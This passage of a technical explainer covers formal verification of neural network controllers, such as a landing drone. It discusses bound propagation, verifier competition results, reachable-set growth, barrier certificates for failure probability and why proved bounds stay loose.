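The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of each neuron separately, without accounting for the connection between them. Neuron A lies between 0 and 3, and neuron B lies between 0 and 2. The largest possible A minus the smallest possible B is 3, so the proof fails. No input produces this combination, because A is 3 only when x is 2, and B is then 2, not 0.

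Linear bounds keep some of it. A method called CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so that every limit remains a formula in x. Over this box, A is never above 0.75x + 1.5, and B is never below αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most

1.5 + (0.75 − α)x.

With α = 1, the largest value of this formula is 2, at x = −2. With α = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the formula equals 1.5 for every input. An extension, α-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound. Here it halves the interval bound to 1.5, which is still above 1.2.

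The verifier can now split the box at x = 0. In the left half, B is zero and A is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. In the right half, neither ReLU changes its input, so A is x + 1, B is x, and the linear bounds give an output of exactly 1. Both halves pass, which completes the proof. Interval bounds would also succeed with enough splitting, but they give a bound of 1 + w for a piece of width w in the right half, so that half alone would need ten pieces.

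Branch and bound splits a region only where the bounds are too loose, and discards each piece that passes. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines branch and bound with linear bounds and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. But the number of pieces rises steeply with the number of inputs. Halving each input's range gives 32 pieces for five inputs and 4,096 for twelve. For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on neurons instead, treating "this ReLU outputs zero" and "this ReLU passes its input through" as separate cases.

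### Hard in the worst case

Once a verifier has fixed every ReLU in one of these two states, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and no known method always avoids searching a large share of them. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of other search problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

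One benchmark in the annual competition for neural network verifiers turns logic puzzles into small ReLU networks. Solving a puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds. Each network can produce a forbidden output only if its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

This result concerns the worst case, and a network trained to do a useful job may be much easier to verify. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 neurons each and so up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. When researchers first tried to verify them, some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all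 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The winner needed about two seconds for many of them.

### What verifiers can settle about a network alone

In VNN-COMP, each tool receives a network, a box of inputs and a property, and has a limited time to prove that the property holds throughout the box or find a counterexample. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 questions in its main track. Seven tools completed the 2025 evaluation (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

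Much of this success comes from branch and bound and other refinements. A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty.

| Networks | Weights and other parameters | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
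|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36, all counterexamples |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties let only one pixel vary, a change too small to switch the state of most neurons. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound tightly with straight lines, and their properties let every pixel vary. The traffic-sign networks use functions that jump between −1 and 1, and no tool proved any of their properties.

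A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, and its developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one, on a benchmark built to contain hard-to-find counterexamples.

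Some errors may have gone unnoticed, because the competition doesn't check proofs directly. For most questions, a wrong claim of safety is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers hold, 77 more than the winning tool could prove. This may be a real advance, but a faulty tool could have reported the same result undetected, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the cases with easily found counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

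### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic. Computers usually run networks with about seven significant digits and round after every operation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different processors. If a proof leaves no margin for these differences, the running network may violate a limit that the formula satisfies.

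Rounding also complicated judging at VNN-COMP. In earlier years, the judges accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of meeting the stated conditions. This effectively enlarged the box and relaxed the property, so the judges could count both one tool's proof of the original property and another's counterexample to the relaxed version as correct.

In 2026 the organisers required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within the stated box, and they ran the network on that input in one fixed software environment. If the output violated the property with no tolerance, the counterexample counted as correct and overruled any tool that had claimed a proof. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating it, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but its answer could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a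 compromise, because the reference run also involves rounding.

A verifier's own rounding can make its bounds slightly too narrow, which is a more serious problem for safety. One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third and gave no wrong answers, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't make the same claim for graphics processors. An engineer could also prove a slightly stricter limit for the drone, such as a tilt below 14.9 degrees when the real limit is 15. The extra tenth of a degree is far larger than typical rounding errors in one decision.

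### Why errors grow in the closed loop

A limit on each rotor command doesn't show that the drone lands safely, so tools for the closed loop calculate the reachable set one decision at a time. Each calculation starts from the previous set, so any over-estimate carries forward.

Suppose the drone starts up to one metre to the left or right of the pad's centre, and the controller halves the offset at each decision. After ten decisions, the real offset is at most a millimetre. A tool that bounds the offset and the correction separately starts with an offset between −1 and 1 metres and a correction between −0.5 and 0.5. Because it ignores how the correction depends on the offset, it must allow for a correction in the wrong direction, so its new range is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten decisions, the range extends about 58 metres either way, and it keeps growing without limit even though the controller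 is stable.

Better tools use formulas that connect each command to the state that produced it. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, does this by representing sets with polynomials. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines the linear bounds above with polynomial approximations of the machine's motion. These methods reduce the over-estimate but don't remove it. If the calculated set still widened by 1% relative to the true one at each decision, it would be 1.6 times the true width after 50 decisions and about 390 times after 600.

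Even the way a formula is written can affect whether a proof succeeds. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example in which a proof requires that a quantity never be positive. Interval bounds on the usual formula for this quantity allow values up to 1.5, so the proof fails. An algebraically equal formula in which the uncertain terms appear fewer times gives an upper bound of exactly zero, and the proof succeeds.

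### The current limits for whole machines

The equivalent competition for closed loops is a category of ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. The controllers had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs. The organisers reused the 2025 benchmarks because several remained unsolved, and the verdicts hardly changed. The most notable progress was in speed. For example, the tool JuliaReach verified a double pendulum in 14 minutes instead of 40.

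The table shows the time each of three tools needed for a proof, with a dash where it did not produce one.

| Task | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climb | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | 10 s, for starting ranges 1% as wide |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
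| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | 227 s, for starting ranges 40% as wide | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | 7 s, for half the range of starting speeds |

The quadrotor is the closest match to the landing drone. It has 12 state variables and is controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which issues commands ten times a second. It has to climb and settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds. The proof covers every starting state in which the three positions and three velocities are each within 0.4 of zero and the other six variables, which describe angles and rotation, are exactly zero. The model has no wind or sensor error.

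CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took nearly an hour because it had to split the starting box into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach's sets grew too quickly for a proof, although its simulations suggested that the controller works. JuliaReach did succeed when each of the six starting ranges was a hundredth as wide, but covering the original box would take a trillion boxes of that size, or about 300,000 years of computation at ten seconds per box. The proof might also work with somewhat larger boxes, but the gap between the tools shows how much their success depends on the way they represent sets.

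The landing example is much harder because it has 600 decisions instead of 50, the drone can start tilted, and wind and sensor errors act throughout. If CROWN-Reach had to split the range of each of the six remaining variables into four parts, it would have 4,096 times as many pieces. The running time would then grow from an hour to more than five months, not counting the other 550 decisions.

The pole-balancing task comes closest to the landing in its number of decisions. Its controller acts 50 times a second for ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the calculated sets grow. The system has only four state variables, but CORA could verify it only after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original starting states.

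The spacecraft docking benchmark has remained unsolved since at least 2025. The motion follows linear equations and the controller has only two hidden layers, but the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other craft. CORA's simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set it computes grows uncontrollably. The safety margin is also small. At one corner of the box of starting states, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% would make the proof fail.

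The tools also found some controllers unsafe. Three of them showed that the controller in an airplane benchmark lets the aircraft leave its safe range. A verdict can also depend on details of the model, such as how often the network updates. The benchmarks have it update at fixed intervals, but the fourth tool, immrax, models it as responding continuously. The other three tools proved a single pendulum safe with an update every twentieth of a second. With continuous updates, immrax found a starting state from which the same controller fails.

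### Proving one step instead of following all of them

An engineer can avoid the growth of reachable sets by finding a property that holds for a single step from every state in a region. The best-known example uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces this measure, the system must approach the goal, however many steps it runs for. The engineer must also show that the system cannot leave the region where the proof holds. Li and colleagues explain how to write the controller, the machine's equations and the Lyapunov function as one large formula that α,β-CROWN can check like any other network.

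VNN-COMP included two benchmarks of this kind. One was about the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions. The quadrotor model was a small ReLU network trained to imitate the real equations, so the proofs apply to that approximation. The other benchmark was a set of safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The winner proved six of the 12 certificates correct and found errors in the other six.

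The single-step approach does not depend on the number of decisions, but the verifier has to cover an often large region of states instead of a small starting box. Someone also has to find a suitable function, which may not exist for a controller trained without a proof in mind.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The robot navigation benchmark in ARCH-COMP tests whether training can make a controller easier to verify. A robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, controlled by one of two networks of the same size. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, which favoured weights that keep the set of outputs small. On this benchmark, that small change in training made more difference than a year's work on the tools. CORA verified the second controller about 180 times faster, and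 CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640. JuliaReach and immrax could prove only the second controller safe.

Harapanahalli and colleagues make the proof part of training. Their network controls a quadrotor model with ten state variables and has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. A second network learns a measure of distance between states. The aim is contraction, meaning that any two paths of the quadrotor move closer together over time by this measure. At every training step, linear bounds give an upper limit on how badly the contraction condition could fail anywhere in the region. Training reduces that limit, and the proof is complete when it reaches zero.

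This took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region extends ten metres from the centre in every direction and includes speeds up to five metres per second along each axis and tilts up to 22.5 degrees, which makes it far larger than the starting box in ARCH-COMP. But the proof does not yet show that the quadrotor stays in this region, or that its commands stay within what the motors can deliver. In simulation, some paths left the region and came back, but the proof does not guarantee that they will.

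In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) start from a conventional planning controller that already has a safety proof. The planner repeatedly plans several steps ahead, which takes too much computation for small processors, so they train a network to imitate it. The planner is designed to tolerate command errors of up to ε, so its guarantees also hold for the network if the network's commands never differ from the planner's by more than ε.

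Proving that the network's commands stay within ε of the planner's requires knowing how quickly both controllers' commands can change between nearby states. If the combined rate is L and the network's error on its training examples is at most ε₀, every state the machine visits must have a training example within a distance of (ε − ε₀)/L. That example must also lie in a region where the planner's commands vary smoothly, and choosing a spacing of examples that ensures this takes trial and judgment.

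The method is demonstrated on a chemical reactor with four state variables. For a drone with twelve, the amount of training data would be a serious obstacle. If each variable has a range of 1 and every state needs a training example within 0.1 of it in each variable, four variables take 625 examples and twelve take about 244 million.

### What easier proofs cost

The method of Alsmeier and colleagues loses performance because its planner has to stay away from its limits by a margin that covers the possible effects of the network's errors. If a small difference between two states can grow by 10% per step, the margin 20 steps ahead is 57 times the error that one wrong command can cause. A drone with such margins would have to fly more slowly or avoid landings it could have made safely. A more accurate network allows smaller margins but needs more closely spaced training data.

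One VNN-COMP benchmark uses image classifiers trained so that small changes to an image provably leave the answer the same. With changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, one such network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0%. For changes four times as large, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were certified. A wider network at the smaller setting classified 85.4% correctly, but the certified share fell to 60.3%, partly because more proofs ran out of time.

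Sasaki and colleagues compare how long the two navigation controllers take to verify, but not how quickly or smoothly each one drives, so there are no comparable figures for them. Controllers may lose less performance than classifiers, since a good controller usually reacts smoothly. But a drone that must respond sharply to a sudden gust needs commands that change quickly with its state, and these are the hardest to enclose.

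### Where AI-written proofs could help

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean, in which a small, trusted program checks every step. They can also write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in VNN-COMP 2026, settling 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, with no wrong answers. The competition did not require tools to supply proofs that a separate program could check, but Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for it.

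The most direct use of AI-written proofs would be to remove errors in the verifiers. An AI system could prove once that a verifier's code is correct, including its rounding, and every later result would then come from a checked program. AI could also look for better ways to set up a proof. Harapanahalli and colleagues found their rearranged formula by understanding why the usual one gave loose bounds, and finding a suitable Lyapunov function takes similar insight. With a good function, it can be enough to check one decision instead of calculating over 600.

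If a network is unsafe, a single input that triggers the fault is enough to prove it. Proving safety can be much harder. A standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that some safe networks have no short safety proof in any formal language, so even a perfect proof writer would need impractically long proofs for them. The ACAS Xu results suggest that trained controllers may rarely need such long proofs. An unsafe controller, like the one in the airplane benchmark, has no safety proof, so the only remedy is to change it.

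## Why are proved bounds on failure probability so loose?

A deterministic proof covers every gust up to some limit, but it gives no failure rate. If the engineer has a probability distribution for the wind, they can use a barrier certificate, which is a function of the machine's state whose properties prove a bound on the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. As with a Lyapunov function, the engineer checks a single step from every state instead of following all 600 decisions.

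The resulting bounds can be very loose. In one published example, a certificate proves that a system fails at most 61% of the time, while the true failure rate is about one in nine billion billion.

### A score that cannot rise on average

A barrier certificate gives each state x a number B(x), which works like a danger score. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, list the usual four conditions:

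1. B(x) is never negative.
2. B(x) is at most γ in every starting state.
3. B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
4. From any state that is not unsafe, the average value of B after one step is at most B(x).

If all four hold, the system reaches an unsafe state with probability at most γ.

The fourth condition makes the score a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. An example is the money of a gambler who never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. If the chance were higher, stopping at 100 dollars would leave the gambler with more than one dollar on average.

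The same proof works for the drone. Suppose we freeze the score as soon as the drone enters an unsafe state, and let p be the probability that this happens within n steps. After n steps, the frozen score is at least 1 on landings where the drone has entered an unsafe state and at least 0 on the others, so its average is at least p. That average started at γ or less and never rose, so p ≤ γ. This holds for every n, so the bound covers unlimited time. This result is Ville's inequality.

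Proving the landing target requires the score to be at most 0.000001 in every starting state and at least 1 in every state where the drone is tipped too far or about to hit the ground too fast.

The proof can loosen the bound in two places. It treats the score B as 0 after a safe landing, so any score left over at the end raises the bound unnecessarily. It also treats B as 1 in an unsafe state, although B may be much larger there. If B is 50 in an unsafe state that the drone has a 1% chance of entering next, that state adds 0.5 to the average instead of 0.01.

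### A small penalty at every step

The fourth condition is hard to meet when disturbances never stop. In the state with the lowest score, a gust can only raise the score, so the average must rise from there unless the score is the same everywhere the drone might go next. Most methods therefore let the average rise by up to c per step. Over T steps, the bound becomes

γ + cT.

A penalty of c = 0.0001 per step adds 0.06 over the drone's 600 decisions, which is 60,000 times the target. Even if γ were zero, c would have to be at most one in 600 million to meet the target.

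The penalty also has to be large enough for the worst state. If the average score rises by 0.0001 only when the drone is tilted steeply, the formula still adds 0.0001 at every step of every landing, even those where the drone stays level.

*LUCID*, by Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, presents a tool of the same name that builds barrier certificates from recorded transitions, without needing the system's equations. In one simple example, the state halves at each step and then receives a random disturbance with variance 0.01. It starts within 0.5 of zero and becomes unsafe at 0.9 in either direction. LUCID certified a 93.07% chance of staying safe for 15 steps, with γ = 0.006 and c = 0.004. Because the failure bound grows by c at each step, it passes 100% before step 250.

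The true failure probability is much lower than the proved bound. It is about 4 in 100 billion over 15 steps and below 5 in 100 billion over 600. From the worst starting point, reaching 0.9 on the first step would take a disturbance of 6.5 standard deviations, and later steps are even safer.

### A system that almost never fails

Oumer and colleagues use a similar system to compare certificates:

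x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.05w(t),

where w(t) is a fresh random number at each step, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The state starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe states are those between 1.6 and 1.9. The first step takes the state to somewhere around 1 to 1.15, so it jumps over the unsafe band. After that it keeps shrinking towards zero.

The most dangerous start is 2.3. The next state is then 1.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so reaching 1.6 takes a disturbance of nine standard deviations. The probability of that is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹. Later steps add almost nothing, because the state is already far below the band. (Oumer and colleagues end a run when the state leaves the range from 0 to 3, so this figure also holds for unlimited time.)

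They then searched for polynomial certificates of increasing degree.

| Degree of polynomial | Certified probability of safety | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00624 | 99.4% |
| 6 | 0.108 | 89.2% |
| 10 | 0.389 | 61.1% |

The best of these bounds is about five billion billion times the true failure probability.

Oumer and colleagues attribute the weak result to reachable states lying very close to the unsafe set. The starting states are only 0.1 away from that set, but the system jumps over it in one step, clearing it by nine standard deviations. The small distance is a problem for the polynomial, which has to be at least 1 at the edge of the unsafe set (1.9) and close to zero at the nearest starting state (2).

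A certificate with abrupt steps has no such difficulty. This one is simple enough to check by hand:

| State | Score B |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | 0 |
| 1.6 to 1.9 (unsafe) | 1 |
| Above 1.9, up to 2.3 | 1.13 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Above 2.3 | 1 |

From any state between 1.9 and 2.3, the chance that the next state is 1.6 or higher is at most 1.13 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the average score does not rise. From a state below 1.6, reaching the band would take a next state at least 16 standard deviations above its average, so the average score rises by less than 10⁻⁵⁷. Over 600 steps, these increases total less than 10⁻⁵⁴. The certificate therefore proves a failure bound of 1.13 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is almost exactly the true value.

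More generally, the exact probability of failing from each state is itself a valid certificate. It is never negative, it equals 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it equals its average value one step later. The four conditions therefore allow an exact bound, and the gap in this example comes from the template, the family of functions that the program searches.

Researchers like polynomials because a technique called sum-of-squares programming can prove the conditions for all states at once. A solver chooses the coefficients so that each condition requires only that a sum of squared polynomials is not negative, which is always true. A higher degree allows sharper bends but quickly increases the computation needed, especially with many variables. A polynomial of degree ten has 11 coefficients in one variable and 646,646 in twelve. The technique also needs polynomial equations of motion. Most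 neural networks are not polynomials, so an engineer would have to replace the drone's controller with a polynomial approximation and account for the error.

### Several functions instead of one

Oumer and colleagues improve the bound by using several simple functions in turn. The first function scores the starting state, the second scores the state after one step, and so on. Each must be at least 1 in unsafe states, and the average value of the next function after a step can be at most α times the current function's value. Only the last function, which scores all later states, has to be a supermartingale. In a further version, even the last function may rise a little on single steps, as long as it doesn't rise on average over every k steps.

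| Cubic certificates | Certified probability of safety |
|---|---|
| Two functions | 0.141 |
| Three functions | 0.27 |
| Three functions, k = 2 | 0.395 |
| Four functions, k = 3 | 0.495 |

The last two combinations of cubics do better than the single polynomial of degree ten, but the best failure bound is still 50.5%.

Much of that remaining bound comes from an unnecessary term. The formula for two functions is γ(1 + α), or γ + γα, where the first γ allows for the system starting in an unsafe state. No starting state here is unsafe, so this γ can be dropped. The best failure bound from the same four functions then falls from 50.5% to 16.3%, which is still more than a billion billion times the true value.

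A two-variable model of predators and prey shows the same pattern. No single polynomial up to degree eight worked, while two polynomials of degree five certified a 0.856 probability of safety. The number of prey starts between 6 and 7 and drops to about 2.2 or less in the first step, skipping the unsafe band from 3 to 5. The random changes are only around 0.01 per step, so a failure is practically impossible, yet the proved bound on its probability is 14%. The best result was a certified probability of 0.9997, for a population model with four variables. That gives a failure bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the landing target.

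### Working backwards from the last step

In principle, dynamic programming can calculate the failure probability exactly. Let V_k(x) be the chance of failing within the next k steps from state x. With no steps left, V_0 is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For each additional step, V_k(x) remains 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it is the average of V_(k−1) over the possible next states. Six hundred rounds of this calculation would give the drone's failure probability from every starting state, but it is difficult to store a value for every combination of 12 continuous variables.

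Chen, Li and Yin (2025) show in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* that the usual conditions keep a certificate, together with its penalties, above the exact values in every round. This helps explain why the bounds are loose, because one function must bound both the chance of failing in the last tenth of a second and the chance of failing in the next minute, which differ greatly. They also found that the usual conditions are needlessly strict in unsafe states, where the exact value is always 1, and proposed weaker conditions that still give a valid bound.

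In *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) follow the exact calculation more closely by using a separate polynomial, with its own penalty, for each number of remaining steps. If the polynomials could match the exact values, every penalty would be zero. They report that the certified bounds come close to simulated safety rates for three systems over ten steps.

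Their simplest benchmark has one state variable, so the published bounds can be checked by hand. The state starts within 0.1 of zero, grows by 5% and receives a random disturbance at each step, and has to stay within 1 of zero. If the stated figure of 0.01 is the variance of the disturbance, at least 2.0% of runs from the worst start fail within ten steps, so the published bound of 2.8% is tight. But at least 9.9% fail within 15 steps, which would make the published bound of 4.4% invalid. If 0.01 is the standard deviation, the bounds are valid but not tight, because the true failure probability over 15 steps is below 10⁻⁴³.

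The paper's two lowest bounds, both for an oscillator, have a similar problem. They are about 0.7 failures per million runs over 15 steps and 1.0 per million over 20 steps. Under the printed equations, the oscillator moves from (5, 5), one corner of its starting set, to about (5.5, −7.5) in a single step. That is outside the stated range of −7 to 7, so neither bound can hold if leaving the range counts as a failure. The approach is mathematically sound, but these results do not show how tight its bounds are in practice.

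The method's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. For a car model with four state variables, five steps took 345 seconds and ten took 721. At that rate, 600 steps would take 12 hours, which is feasible, but the drone has three times as many variables. The penalties from all 600 steps would also have to add up to less than one in a million.

### Neural certificates and the cost of checking them

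A neural network can change more sharply than a low-degree polynomial, so it can come closer to the exact failure probability. But its form doesn't guarantee the four conditions, so someone has to prove that they hold in every state.

*Training with Hard Constraints* makes this proof part of training. The method divides the state space into cells and, much as verifiers do, bounds the certificate's value and average rate of change in each one. It splits cells where the bounds are too loose, and training continues until no cell can violate a condition. The table shows what was needed to certify a 95% chance of success for one family of systems.

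| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Going from four variables to five multiplied the number of cells by 5.6. If each further variable did the same, twelve variables would need about 60 billion cells. At the same computing time per cell, that would take more than 600 years. Training a neural controller along with its certificate is also slow. It took 23 hours for a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables changing from near-hover to forward flight.

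A stricter target would require smaller cells. The certificate is at most 1 in starting states, and the bound on failure probability is 1 divided by the certificate's minimum in unsafe states. A minimum of 20 proves a bound of 5%, but proving a bound of one in a million requires a minimum of a million. The certificate then has to rise much more steeply between starting and unsafe states, and the limits on a steep function are loose unless the cells are small.

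The same paper has a faster version that checks random states instead of cells. It handled a ten-variable system in 94 seconds and gave a success probability of 0.999994, or six failures per million. This figure is not a proved bound, because it follows only if the conditions hold at every state. The samples show, with very high confidence, that the conditions hold outside a region containing at most 0.013% of the states, weighted by how often the sampler picks them. A controller might steer the system into that region on every run, so these few states could account for much of the risk.

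Checking takes most of the effort in other work too. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) describe it as the main computational bottleneck, with the computation required depending on both the size of the network and the number of state variables. They put linear bounds on the network's slope as well as its value, which lets them check larger networks, but only for systems without random disturbances. Oumer and colleagues mention a program that found certificates in about two minutes, but a general-purpose solver was still checking them when it reached its six-hour limit.

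Some systems have a structure that removes this difficulty. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Both systems are monotone: raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable later. In the traffic network, for instance, more cars on one road now never lead to fewer cars anywhere later. If higher values are also always more dangerous, checking the highest corner of a cell is enough to check the whole cell, and the number of simulator runs can grow in proportion to the number of variables.

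A drone is not monotone, because a controller that corrects a tilt to the right may overshoot to the left. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but this can bring back the overestimates that make reachable sets grow. Their certificates also give a yes-or-no answer for disturbances within fixed limits rather than a probability.

LUCID is one of the few tools applied to a system with both random disturbances and a neural controller. It estimates the average effect of one step from recorded transitions, then builds a certificate from sine and cosine waves. In its hardest test, a neural network steered a car past another vehicle. After 94 minutes of computing, LUCID certified at least a 53.66% chance of staying safe for five steps. Simulations from selected starting points gave safety rates of about 95–100% across the benchmarks.

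A 46% bound on the probability of failure over five steps is of little use to anyone deciding whether to let the car overtake. In these tests, the guarantee also applies only to the model that LUCID estimated from the data, not to the real system. Casablanca and colleagues can add a margin for the difference between the two, but that would make the bound even looser.

### Dividing the state space into cells

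Another approach is to approximate the exact backward calculation on a grid, without looking for a certificate. It has three steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells.
2. For each pair of cells, calculate the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first to the second in one step, over all possible positions within the first cell.
3. Work backwards from the last step, always using the most pessimistic probabilities that these ranges allow.

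The second step produces an interval Markov chain, which does not rely on a smooth template. The step-shaped certificate for the one-dimensional example is essentially a very coarse grid with well-chosen edges.

The bounds are loose because the cells are wide. Suppose one cell contains drones tilted between 10 and 12 degrees. The calculation has to treat every drone in that cell as if it were at the most dangerous point, and does so again at the next step, even though there may be no real path through all of these points. Smaller cells reduce the error, but dividing each of the drone's 12 variables into ten intervals already makes a trillion cells. Storing one number per cell would take about eight terabytes, and a full table of transitions would have 10²⁴ entries.

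*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives results for such tools in the competition's category for systems with random behaviour. One of them, IntervalMDP.jl, gave nearly exact answers for a robot moving in a plane. With 1,681 cells, its upper and lower bounds on the probability of success differed by an average of 0.02 percentage points.

The results were much worse with more variables. One test used a seven-variable model of a building's heating and aimed to keep one room within half a degree of its target for six steps. The tool used 4.9 million cells and took nearly two hours to compute a controller, but the probability it could guarantee was below 10⁻¹⁰ from every starting state. The upper bound was close to 1, so the calculation established almost nothing. For a vehicle with seven variables, a run of about 31 hours gave a lower bound of exactly zero,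 because no cell fitted entirely inside the target area.

SySCoRe, another tool in the competition, avoided this problem for the building by first reducing the model to two variables. It then used nine million cells, took 71 seconds, and certified a probability of 0.973 from the best starting state. Abate and colleagues warn that different tools use different versions of the seven-variable building model, so the comparison is rough. Still, the increase from almost zero to 0.973 suggests that simplifying a model can help more than refining its grid.

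Reducing the model also loosens the bound, because the proof has to allow for the simplified model drifting away from the original. When SySCoRe reduced a four-variable model of the building to two variables, this allowance was 0.0054 per step. That is acceptable for keeping a room warm, but it is about three million times the average risk per decision that the landing target permits.

### Measuring the inputs on which a network goes wrong

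A third option starts from the neural network alone. A verifier can bound the total probability of the inputs in a box that cause a bad output, instead of proving that there are none. It splits the box into pieces and sorts them into proved safe, proved unsafe and undecided. The probability of a bad output is at most the combined probability of the last two groups. It then splits the undecided pieces again, starting with the most probable.

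The output of the toy network from the previous section rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from −1 to 0. Suppose the output must not exceed 0.9, and the input follows a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The output exceeds the limit when the input is above −0.1, which happens for about 3.4 in every million inputs.

If the verifier has proved only that inputs below −0.25 are safe, the bound is 88 per million. Extending the proof to −0.125 reduces the bound to 6.1 per million, and extending it to −0.11 reduces it to 4.3, about a quarter above the true value. The verifier needs to be precise only near the point where the output crosses the limit, and the probability of each piece is easy to calculate.

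This works well for a single decision with a known distribution of inputs. For the drone, the engineer may know the distribution of the wind, but the measurements that reach the network at decision 300 depend on the 299 commands before it. A bad command at that point may also do no harm. To cover a whole landing, the engineer would have to treat all 600 decisions as one function of the starting state and every disturbance. With 12 starting variables and one random number per decision, that function has 612 inputs, and halving the range of each would give about 10¹⁸⁴ pieces.

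A verifier would not need to split every input, but no general method avoids the difficulty. Finding one bad input can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle. Calculating the exact probability of bad inputs can be as hard as counting all the puzzle's solutions, which computer scientists believe is even harder.

### The certified figures beside the landing target

PRoTECT, the competition's tool for polynomial barrier certificates, took between 0.1 and 32 seconds on seven benchmarks with one to four state variables, and certified safety probabilities from 0.75 to 0.999. The organisers set the required probability as high as possible for each benchmark, so these probabilities are close to the best the tool could prove with its settings.

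| Method and system | State variables | Steps covered | Certified probability | Failure bound as a multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumer and colleagues, population model | 4 | Unlimited | 0.9997 | 300 |
| PRoTECT, room temperature | 1 | Not stated | 0.999 | 1,000 |
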